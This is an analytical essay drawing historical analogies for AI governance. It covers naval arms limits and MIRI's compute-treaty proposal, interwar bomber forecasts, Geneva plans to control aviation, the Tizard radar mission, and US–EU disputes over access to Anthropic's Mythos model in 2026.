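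These limits are consistent with each other. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If a training run uses half that capacity, 16 chips would need about a week to reach the monitored level and two years to reach the banned one. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, would reach the banned level in about 15 minutes if all its chips could work on one run.

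One version of the draft appears on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It adds a limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, the further training of a finished model. Without that limit, developers could presumably shift computing power to post-training, much as navies built more cruisers once the Washington treaty capped their battleships. A note to the draft cites the treaty's table of the ships each navy had to scrap, and the 1991 American-Soviet treaty that capped each side at 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads.

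The Washington treaty, however, contained two kinds of limit, and MIRI's draft uses only one of them. The first was an equal ceiling of 35,000 tons on every new battleship, whoever owned it. The second was a ratio between national totals, 525,000 tons for America and 315,000 for Japan, which wrote into law that Japan ranked below America. MIRI's thresholds are equal ceilings, so China and the United States would face the same ban on large training runs, and neither would have to agree that the other deserved more chips. The leader would still give up more in practice, since it is about to train the largest models.

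### Five to three in chips

No prominent proposal seems to divide compute between the two countries by ratio, so what follows is hypothetical. The research group Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the AI compute acquired since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including the chips that China makes itself. If the world total is 100, a ratio of 5 to 3 could work in three ways:

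| Rule | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 72 | 10 | About 7 to 1 |
| China stays where it is | 17 | 10 | America gives up 77% of its compute |
| America stays where it is | 72 | 43 | China may grow to more than four times its present size |
| Their combined total stays the same | 51 | 31 | America gives up 29%, China may triple |

No American government would be likely to sign any of these. Japan's ratio, by contrast, moved it only from 55 percent of the American fleet to 60. A compute treaty that stayed as close to the existing balance would set a ratio of about 7 to 1 in America's favor, which China seems unlikely to sign. Japan got three-fifths of America's tonnage with less than a fifth of its output, while China would get about a seventh of America's compute with an economy nearly two-thirds the size.

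The gap between the largest individual sites is wider still. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares Colossus 2 with Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. It estimates Horinger's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip as the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much. A 5 to 3 ratio could be reached by letting Huawei expand Horinger more than eightfold or by making SpaceX switch off about 88 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site by early 2028.

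China couldn't make enough chips by itself to use a bigger allowance. Huawei was on course to produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). For China to reach 43 in the table, the United States would have to sell it the advanced chips that its export controls restrict. A 5 to 3 treaty would therefore mean dropping one of Washington's main AI policies.

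Any fixed total would also soon restrict computing capacity. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that trend continues, a total set at today's level would be about a ninth or less of what the world would otherwise have in two years. Negotiators could let the total rise on a schedule, but then they'd have to agree on the schedule as well as the shares.

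### Whether chips can stand in for tonnage

A cap can work as the naval one did only if governments can count the unit being capped and detect evasion. The amount of that unit a country holds must also reflect its power, and the parties must accept the rank the ratio gives them.

R Street argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage that governments could usefully count, because a model's number of parameters doesn't correlate well with its capability. That's a fair objection to counting parameters, but MIRI plans to count chips and the operations they perform. Chips are a better candidate because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Inspectors could count most new chips as they left TSMC's factories, although chips made inside China would need separate monitoring.

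Deciding how much each chip should count is harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. It is slow at arithmetic but has a lot of memory bandwidth, and it is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of its AI computing power, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese report by 何 (2026) on Epoch AI's figures. Each government would argue for the unit that suited it.

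It is also unclear whose quota a chip should count against. A battleship belonged to one navy, but an AI chip can belong to an American company, sit in Malaysia and train models for a Chinese company. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (probably between 1.8 and 4.8 million), and that about a million of those are abroad and rented over the internet. China's share of the world total is 14 percent if the rented chips are counted as Chinese and 9 percent if they are not. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. These companies have data centres in many countries.

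A battleship's tonnage was a fairly good measure of its power for as long as battleships mattered. Compute is a looser measure of an AI model's capability because training methods improve. Stanford HAI describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A training limit that keeps developers well short of superintelligence this year might not do so in five years. MIRI proposes letting the agreement's technical staff change the thresholds and banning research that would make training more efficient. The Washington treaty had no such ban and left naval architects free to design whatever they liked within the limits. A research ban would also be much harder to enforce than a limit on hardware, although Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such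 research.

### What inspectors could see

The estimate for Horinger shows how much outsiders can learn without anyone's permission. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to count the cooling units on the roofs and estimate how much power each building could use. They excluded one zone because it had too few units. In one image, coloured ghosts around the fans showed that the blades were turning, so the building was probably in use. They then estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. Even so, their 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a wider uncertainty than British ministers had in 1909 about how many dreadnoughts Germany would have three years later.

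Large sites are also the easiest to count. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so very large AI data centres Epoch AI was tracking in July 2026, built or under construction, amounted to about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. Three were in China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese compute as a lower bound because the data are so opaque.

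Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. Smuggling does leave traces in trade statistics. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. But such traces may appear too late to stop a training run. This evidence also comes from American export controls, which China has no reason to help enforce, whereas under a treaty it would have agreed to inspections.

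Some critics argue that inspections wouldn't help. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, call it a category error to count and cap AI like a class of weapon, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change for an inspector to find. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules.

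The argument about the brief and the phishing campaign counts against a treaty that controls how people use a model. It applies less strongly to a limit on training, because training requires thousands of specialised chips running together. Scher and colleagues propose finding those chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then have continuous physical access to the chips to check whether they were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this monitoring, but engineers would have to develop them first.

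Dodge and Hochberg prefer strict export controls, which also depend on tracking chips, and they admit that governments enforce the current controls poorly. Their position is still coherent, because export controls can slow China down even if some chips get through, whereas a treaty that only one side broke could leave the other worse off than no treaty. That's why MIRI asks for far more intrusive checks than the naval powers accepted. In 1922, a year of undetected cheating would have produced only part of one ship.

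A government could also act faster after leaving MIRI's agreement than Japan could after the Washington treaty expired. Japan had no new battleship ready at that point, and *Yamato* entered service only in December 1941. A government that left MIRI's agreement would still have its data centres, since the agreement would limit their use without removing them, and it could start a forbidden training run as soon as it expelled the inspectors.

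### Who would accept second place

Dodge and Hochberg say that China favours arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone slowed down, which they treat as a reason not to sign. But Katō accepted the Washington treaty for much the same reason, and Japan's self-interest made the treaty possible. It is harder to explain why the leader would sign. In 1922 the United States got lower spending and an end to a race that Congress didn't want to pay for. MIRI says that today the leader would gain survival, but this will persuade only governments that think superintelligence might kill everyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

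Official talks have not got as far as limits. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). By 19 November they were disagreeing publicly again, with Trump rejecting global regulation of AI and Xi calling for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

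Before one of the leaders' summits, R Street recommended something close to a dialogue and a channel for incidents. It advised continuing to talk, preparing for crises and signing nothing that constrains American companies. Hughes, by contrast, opened the 1921 Washington conference by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships, and he listed the 30 American ships first.

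## Aviation between the wars and the fear of a decisive weapon

The Washington treaty limited aircraft carriers but not aircraft. Over the next decade, many Europeans came to believe that bombers would decide the next war within weeks by attacking cities until a government gave in. The bombing in 1940 had far less effect than people had feared. The episode is a warning for anyone who expects AI to give one state a decisive advantage soon.

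### The knock-out blow

The Italian general Giulio Douhet set out the theory in *The Command of the Air* (1921). Armies had been stuck in trenches for most of the First World War, and Douhet proposed to bypass them by air. An air force would first destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground, along with the factories that made them. Then it would drop explosives, incendiaries and gas on the cities until the inhabitants made their government sue for peace. He saw little use in fighters or anti-aircraft guns, because the defender would have to be strong everywhere to stop an attacker who could choose any target.

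British writers had already reached a similar view. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) traces it to a 1916 article and credits its popularity to Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves, who wrote an alarming series for *The Times* in 1922. By the 1930s, according to *Spectre and spectacle* (2023), experts expected hundreds of thousands of deaths within weeks and starving refugees who would want peace on any terms.

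Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and a leading member of the government, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". His speech, *A Fear for the Future* (1932), argued mostly from geometry. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so each sector of a town's defences would contain tens or hundreds of cubic miles of sky, often full of cloud. No country could put up enough fighters to find them. The only defence, he said, was to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy".

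Hardly anyone in Parliament disputed this. In a later debate described in Airminded's *It's that quote again* (2019), both sides relied on Baldwin's phrase. Baldwin concluded from it that Britain needed an air force as large as its rivals', while Labour concluded that air forces were futile.

### Fifty casualties a ton

Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, traced the government's casualty forecasts to the Air Staff's 1924 assumption, made after studying the German raids of 1917–18, that every ton of bombs would cause 50 casualties. Whenever the Air Staff raised its estimate of the tonnage Germany could drop, officials multiplied the new estimate by 50. Titmuss reports in *The Expected Consequences* that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments didn't know where the 50 came from. The Air Raid Precautions Department later raised it to 72,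 based on reports that 42 tons had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona.

Titmuss compared the forecasts with the results in another chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*:

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | About 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Killed | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
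| Injured | 1.2 million in 60 days | About 235,000 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in a year | 222,000 in the whole war |
| Houses damaged | 1 to 2 million in a year | About 3.5 million in the whole war |

The appendix *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* lists 60,595 deaths, including those caused by flying bombs and rockets.

Part of the error was an overestimate of tonnage. Planners thought Germany might drop 3,500 tons on London in the first 24 hours, but the most it ever claimed for one day was 1,184. Bombing was also inaccurate. Over the whole country, 71,000 tons caused 295,000 casualties, or about four a ton, presumably because so many bombs fell on thinly populated ground. British bombing was inaccurate too. The Butt Report of 1941 used crews' photographs to show that only about one in three of the aircraft thought to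 have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. Poor aim can't explain the gap between forecast and actual casualties in large cities, where almost any bomb hits something. Titmuss partly credits shelters and other precautions for that gap, and blames officials for relying on a handful of old raids and doing little research on the effects of explosives.

Baldwin's geometric argument failed because fighters could use radar to work out which part of the sky to search. Daylight losses helped push German bombers to attack at night, when each ton of bombs caused fewer casualties. But the switch explains little of the planners' forecasting error, because they had based their multiplier for casualties per ton on night raids.

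The forecasts of panic rested on even less evidence. In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which implied three or four million cases in six months. Reports of 100,000 or more people sheltering in London's Underground night after night in 1917–18 had impressed officials, but going underground during an air raid is sensible. According to a review of Titmuss's *Problems of Social Policy*, mental illness did not increase dramatically during the war, and suicides fell.

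Officials also underestimated how many people bombing would make homeless. The Ministry of Health had sent out a million burial forms before the war, but for every person killed, 35 lost their homes or had to leave them for a time. A ton of bombs on a large city damaged or destroyed about 115 houses.

### Early or wrong

Like interwar forecasts of a knockout blow from the air, predictions that the first state with superintelligence will dominate the rest extrapolate from limited experience. The people making them may be assuming, as Baldwin did, that the defender will not adapt. If so, governments should distrust any plan that depends on a quick victory and ask where its multiplier comes from.

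The best reply is that the forecast was right but early. Less than 13 years after Baldwin's speech, a single aircraft destroyed Hiroshima. Nuclear weapons also meant that far fewer bombers had to get through. Suppose the defenders shoot down a tenth of the attackers on every raid. A fleet of 1,000 bombers shrinks to about 350 after ten raids, which may end a conventional campaign. If each aircraft carries an atomic bomb, the 900 that survive the first raid are more than enough to be decisive. Baldwin even saw roughly where the technology was heading. He thought it pointless to limit the size of aircraft, because scientists would respond with a powerful bomb "about the size of a walnut".

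Conventional bombing eventually matched the casualty forecasts too. In one night in March 1945, American aircraft dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo and killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people. That is around 50 deaths a ton, three times what British planners had assumed. But Japan fought on for five months, so Douhet was still wrong that civilians under such attack would quickly force their government to surrender.

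The reply is right about the bomber's eventual power, though that power depended on nuclear fission, which nobody discovered until 1938. The forecast was still a poor guide to policy in the meantime. Churchill later wrote that ministers considering a quarrel with Hitler had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London". Fear of an attack that Germany couldn't yet carry out made it harder to stand up to Hitler at Munich.

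With AI, a premature forecast of a decisive weapon could come true much sooner than it did with aviation, because new models arrive every few months. Forecasters also have some better evidence than the Air Staff had, because government testers can measure how well a model hacks before anyone uses it in a war. But they can't measure how a country would behave under attack, which is what the planners got most wrong. The record of the 1930s is therefore a good reason to doubt confident predictions of when such a weapon will arrive or how its victim will collapse, though it gives little reason to assume that one will never arrive.

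### Airliners at Geneva

The World Disarmament Conference opened at Geneva in February 1932 with 59 nations present. Some delegates wanted to abolish bombers, but airlines also had large aircraft and crews trained to fly long distances. If every country scrapped its air force, the one with the best airlines might become the strongest air power. Many people in Britain and France expected that to be Germany, which had a thriving civil aviation industry even though the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it to have an air force. Groves had wanted Britain to subsidise its own airlines so that they could form the basis of a wartime bomber fleet.

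The conference couldn't agree on a line between offensive and defensive aircraft either. In May 1932 its Air Commission voted 22 to seven against a German resolution to class all military aviation as offensive. It then decided that all air armaments could serve offensive purposes to some extent, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932).

The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) set out a French plan to transfer every transport aircraft above a certain weight from national airlines to international unions, which would license companies to fly them. Countries could keep smaller civil aircraft and their own airfields. The League could requisition the international fleet at any time, and member states would promise never to seize it. The memorandum left the weight limit as "x" tons and noted that a treaty might have to limit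 engine power as well.

Private plans went further. In 1934 the disarmament campaigner Philip Noel Baker proposed a League air force of about 1,000 aircraft, with bases in smaller countries such as Sweden, where no great power could easily seize them. It would cost £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on air forces. He argued that it would need only fighters, because once national air forces were gone, it would face converted airliners, which purpose-built fighters would outclass. If an aggressor kept bombing cities, the League would use the rest of the world's airliners to bomb the aggressor's own cities.

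Another scheme would have put all civil aircraft under a corporation called World Airways, with at most a tenth of its staff from any one country. The public could buy shares at post offices. The corporation would not be allowed to insure its aircraft against war, so ordinary shareholders would lose money if war broke out.

These proposals came from enthusiasm as well as fear. Zaidi (2021) argues in *The Shape of Things to Come* that they reflected Britain's pride in its aviation and its scientific strength. Internationalists thought that if bombers were powerful enough to wreck civilisation, the League could use them to keep the peace.

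### Why nobody gave up their aircraft

International ownership required governments to trust the League with a force stronger than their own. J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, objected that the League would first have to become a super-state. The Dominion's *Military Aviation* (1933) reported that the American delegate called control of civil aviation neither feasible nor desirable for the United States. The police force also had to be larger and more threatening if more states refused to join. In 1937 Air Commodore L.E.O. Charlton, who supported the idea, accepted that Germany and Italy would stay out and calculated that the League would then need about 3,000 aircraft to keep a one-third margin over the largest national air force.

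In 1933 Britain proposed abolishing bombing from the air, but undermined its proposal by making an exception "for police purposes" in outlying regions, meaning parts of its empire. According to the Press Association's *Aerial Bombing*, the exception caused an outcry, and delegates asked sarcastically why only remote peoples should enjoy this fruit of civilisation. Critics later accused the British air minister of defeating the ban, a charge Scovill examines in *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934*.

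The charge probably puts too much of the blame on Britain. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* describes a conference stuck between French demands for security and German demands for equality, and a British concession on colonial bombing would have met neither. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference adjourned the following June. Zaidi (2021) recounts in *Technological Internationalism* how the idea survived the conference. The United Nations Charter provided for air contingents to enforce its decisions, though no UN air force ever formed. The same internationalists then turned to atomic energy, where the Baruch Plan of 1946 also failed.

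### A ban that leaves the industry alone

No prominent author seems to have based an argument about AI on the airliner problem, but such an argument is easy to make. If a civil product needs only a small change to become a weapon, a ban on the weapon gives the advantage to whoever has the largest civil industry, because they can convert the most products. A treaty would therefore have little effect unless it controlled the whole industry.

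The first premise was weaker for aircraft than people thought. Holman (2013), in *The shadow of the airliner*, calls the converted airliner "in fact a mirage" as a military threat. But the first modern bombers issued to the new German air force were converted Junkers Ju 52 airliners, according to *Some German Military Types* (1939), and Ju 52s took part in the destruction of Guernica in 1937. Both can be true, because airliners seized overnight would have made poor bombers, but the factories and engineers that produced them could soon build military versions, and then better aircraft designed for war.

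The premise that civilian technology can be put to military use is stronger for AI than it was for aircraft. Turning an airliner into a bomber took work and produced an inferior weapon, while an AI model, as Dodge and Hochberg pointed out, needs no conversion. A treaty that bans "military AI" but leaves commercial models alone would probably fail for the reason the French gave in 1932.

The French proposal to control all aircraft above a certain size resembles the limits on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty. Weight was an imperfect measure of an aircraft's usefulness in war, as compute is of a model's capability. But AI would be easier to inspect in one respect. Many countries could build aircraft in the 1930s, whereas nearly all leading AI chips come from one company, so a treaty could start with the chips without taking over every business that uses them. Governments would still have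 to give up some control over a valuable industry, which they refused to do at Geneva. Another approach is to forbid certain purposes and leave the materials in civilian hands, as governments later did with chemicals.

### Learning to use a carrier

While theorists were predicting the knock-out blow, the US Navy was slowly working out what aircraft could do at sea. Its first carrier, the small and slow *Langley*, entered service in 1922. War games at the Naval War College suggested that a carrier should launch as many aircraft as possible in one wave. Captain Joseph Reeves, who had taught there, took charge of the Battle Fleet's aircraft in 1925 and made *Langley*'s crew practise until the ship could operate roughly three times as many aircraft as before.

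The navy also tested carriers in Fleet Problems, large exercises held almost every year from 1923 to 1940. In the 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a surprise attack on the Panama Canal. Umpires ruled that its aircraft had knocked out some of the locks, but that the enemy had sunk *Saratoga* later the same day. Officers could see from this that carriers were powerful in attack but vulnerable themselves.

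Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, compares naval aviation between the wars with military AI in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*. He credits the American success to realistic experiments against a specific opponent, Japan, and to Admiral William Moffett, who made sure that aviators could rise to command carriers and fleets. He wants the Pentagon to test AI in the same way, under the conditions it would face in a conflict with China, which implies that armed services that experiment with a technology will beat those that only buy it.

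Daniels is too hard on Japan, which he says failed to develop officers with aviation experience. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned Pearl Harbor, had commanded a carrier, and in 1941 Japan sent six carriers to sea as a single striking force, which the Americans had not yet done. American shipyards also built far more carriers than Japan's during the war, and Daniels allows that luck may have played a part at Midway. Britain is a better example for his argument. It pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period, and British naval aviation fell behind.

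So experiments helped, but the outcome of the Pacific war also depended on the shipyards. The value of similar experiments with AI depends on how long their lessons last. *Langley*'s crew learned to handle aircraft on a crowded deck, and that knowledge was still useful in 1941 with much faster aircraft. An army that spends a year learning where one AI model makes mistakes may find that the next model makes different ones. It would do better to practise testing models, and to run its exercises often enough to keep up with new ones.

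## Radar, the Tizard Mission and sharing AI with allies

In 1940, British fighters could find German bombers because radar operators on the ground told the pilots where to look. That September, with London under attack, Britain gave the United States its most advanced radar technology, although America was neutral and had promised nothing in return. The results were so good that the gift is probably the best historical argument for an AI leader to share its technology with allies early. But Britain shared because it was short of factories, while today's AI leader also has most of the industrial capacity.

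### The air-defence network of 1940

Britain's coastal radar stations, known as Chain Home, used wavelengths of 10 to 13 metres. Redhead (2001), in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*, gives their range as about 150 miles for an aircraft at 15,000 feet. German radar was also highly developed by 1939, so Britain was not alone in having the technology.

In early tests, the stations' reports were out of date by the time they reached the fighters. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, solved this with telephone lines and a strict chain of reporting. Radar stations and volunteer observers sent their sightings to headquarters, where staff in a "filter room" combined them into one picture of the sky. Controllers then directed squadrons by radio. The RAF Benevolent Fund notes that the observers were needed partly because Chain Home was poor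 at detecting low-flying aircraft. World History Encyclopedia's *Dowding System* counts seven parts in the system, including guns, searchlights and balloons. RUSI's *Force Integration in 1940*, from a British defence think tank, credits the system as a whole with Britain's success. In Horowitz's terms, Britain had the organisational capital to use the radar it had bought.

Chain Home could guide a fighter close enough for its pilot to see a bomber in daylight, but not in the dark. The RAF needed a radar small enough to fit inside the fighter and able to pick out a single aircraft.

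### What the cavity magnetron did

A radar set sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. The width of its beam depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a dish 75 centimetres across gives a beam of roughly 8 degrees. Britain's airborne radar in 1939 used a wavelength of 1.5 metres, and would have needed an antenna 11 metres across, about the wingspan of a Spitfire, to produce an equally narrow beam. With a small antenna, the beam spread so widely that it also hit the ground. Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen (2013), in *The Cavity Magnetron*, explain that the ground's echo hid any aircraft farther away than the fighter's own altitude. A pilot at 10,000 feet could not detect aircraft more than about two miles away.

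Radar engineers knew that shorter waves would help, but their transmitters produced little power at short wavelengths. Mark Oliphant, a physicist at Birmingham University, wanted a tube that could produce a kilowatt at 10 centimetres. John Randall and Henry Boot, who worked in his group, came up with a design in one afternoon in November 1939. Their cavity magnetron was a copper block with a hole through the middle and smaller cavities around it. A magnet made electrons from a central cathode circle past the mouths of the cavities, which resonated at a fixed frequency, much as a bottle hums when someone blows across its neck. The first one had joints closed with sealing wax and produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres in February 1940.

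Randall and Boot were almost certainly unaware that others had got there before them:

| Place | Date | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Laboratories, United States | 1934 | A patent for a magnetron with four cavities | The design allowed only a weak magnetic field |
| Leningrad | 1936–37 | 300 watts at 9 or 10 cm | More power burned out the cathode, and no Soviet radar seems to have used it |
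| Japan | 1939 | 500 watts at 10 cm | A better version followed in 1941, but Japan lacked the factories and magnet material to make many |
| France | Late 1939 | 1 kilowatt, in pulses, at 16 cm | Germany conquered France in June 1940 |

The French tube had metal segments instead of cavities, but it helped the British one work. In May 1940 Maurice Ponte, who ran the French research, brought two samples to the General Electric Company (GEC) at Wembley, which was developing the Birmingham prototype into a version an aircraft could carry. The British did not tell Ponte about the cavities in their own tube. The French cathode had an oxide coating that gave off large currents and survived bombardment by returning electrons. GEC copied the coating, and by August its magnetrons were producing 10 kilowatts.

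### The mission to Washington

Sir Henry Tizard, who chaired the committee behind Britain's radar programme, proposed early in 1940 that Britain disclose its military secrets to the United States and Canada. Evanson writes in *The Tizard Mission* that the war had stretched British industry so far that Britain couldn't exploit its own research. Others worried that the secrets would reach German intelligence, and Brittain writes in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age* (1985) that this fear made the British hesitate to share the magnetron. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, also had doubts about sharing secrets without first agreeing what Britain would get in return. Tizard thought that giving first would work better, because many in Congress wanted to stay neutral and Britain needed American factories more than any particular American secret. Churchill approved the mission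 on 9 August.

Tizard flew ahead, and the rest of his team sailed from Liverpool on 28 August with GEC's magnetron number 12 and a black metal box of manuals, blueprints, circuit diagrams and films. Besides radar, the mission had information on jet engines, gunsights and the proximity fuse, which sets off a shell as it nears its target. Its members also told the physicist Enrico Fermi that an atomic bomb might be possible, but he was sceptical.

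Formal talks began in Washington on 10 September, and at first both sides were careful about how much they revealed. On 19 September the British met a group led by Alfred Loomis, a banker turned physicist who chaired the American government's Microwave Committee. The British described Chain Home and learned that the US Navy already had something very similar. The Americans described their own 10-centimetre experiments, which had stalled for lack of a powerful enough transmitter. The British then showed them the magnetron. *In War and Peace* (Stever 2002), a memoir by a physicist who soon joined the American effort, puts its output at roughly a thousand times that of the best American tube at that wavelength. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that America could now start "two years ahead of where we were".

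Engineers from Bell Laboratories tested the tube in New Jersey on 6 October and measured about 15 kilowatts. The next day they became suspicious, because an X-ray showed eight cavities and the British drawings showed six. A telephone call to Wembley established that GEC had made its first ten magnetrons with six cavities, the eleventh with seven and the twelfth with eight, and in the rush nobody had corrected the drawings. A few days earlier, the British had met Bell expert Arthur Samuel, who held the 1934 patent, so the Americans had had the idea for six years without a tube that worked at high power.

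### What the gift produced

Loomis's committee approved a central laboratory on 18 October. It opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under a deliberately misleading name, the Radiation Laboratory, with a budget of $455,000, and had about 20 physicists by 1 December. At its peak it employed about 4,000 people from 69 academic institutions, and by 1944 it had turned out products worth $640 million. Its magnetrons went into more than 100 radar systems. Brittain puts American spending on radar during the war at over $2 billion, about what the Manhattan Project cost. Ding and Dafoe class radar as an infrastructure asset, and the magnetron later spread to civilian radar and microwave ovens.

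Two British companies had made 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941. Redhead estimates that factories in the United States and Canada made well over a million by the end of the war.

Britain got American-built radar for its night fighters and a partner to share the research. The Radiation Laboratory concentrated on 3-centimetre sets while British laboratories continued with 10-centimetre ones, which were helping aircraft find German submarines by early 1943. But the worst of the German bombing was over by May 1941, before the new sets were available in numbers. The gift also didn't get Britain the Norden bombsight it wanted. Roosevelt wouldn't release it unless someone could show that the Germans already had something like it.

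The mission was a poor exchange of secrets for Britain but a very good way to get radar built. Britain also kept inventing after it gave the magnetron away. In 1941 the Birmingham physicist John Sayers found that connecting alternate segments of the magnetron raised its efficiency from 12 to 55 percent in one test. Oliphant, who was in America at the time, passed the method on, and the Americans and Canadians applied it at once.

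### How atomic sharing ended

British scientists later joined the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep collaborating after the war. Few members of Congress knew of this agreement when they ended most of the collaboration in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the US government from sharing atomic secrets with any other country.

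Germany and Japan had surrendered by then, and America had the uranium, the factories and most of the knowledge it needed. Britain decided to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Congress relaxed the law in 1958. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had again given the two countries an urgent common rival, and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, so it had something to trade.

### The case for giving early

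Nobody of note seems to have applied the Tizard Mission to AI, although Evanson reports that in 2015 the American and British defence secretaries asked their staff for proposals to match its ambition. The argument would be that an AI leader should give allies its best technology before they offer anything back, because the alliance gains more from using it widely than the leader loses by sharing. In 1940 that depended on four conditions:

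- Britain and the American government both wanted Germany to lose.
- Britain had the invention and America had the industry.
- America could produce the device in huge numbers.
- Most of the secret fitted in a box.

### Who got Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, from public release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the programme covered roughly 200 organisations, including the US government. In June Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for general use.

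On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, on national-security grounds. Anthropic withdrew both new models. Constantin reports that some early users, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access.

The European Commission objected within two days, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" in a statement that News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) quoted in German.

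Two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) describes them as American. Washington lifted the controls on 1 July. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Brussels had been negotiating for access.

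AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models at hacking. If that lag also holds for Mythos 5, then after those three months ENISA had only one to four months left to find and fix flaws before anyone could download an equally capable model.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI

The common enemy is the easiest condition to meet, at least for hacking. European and American hospitals run much of the same software, so when a European agency finds and reports a flaw, criminals or Chinese spies can no longer use it against either. But the model that finds the flaw can also exploit it, and every additional user adds to the risk of a leak.

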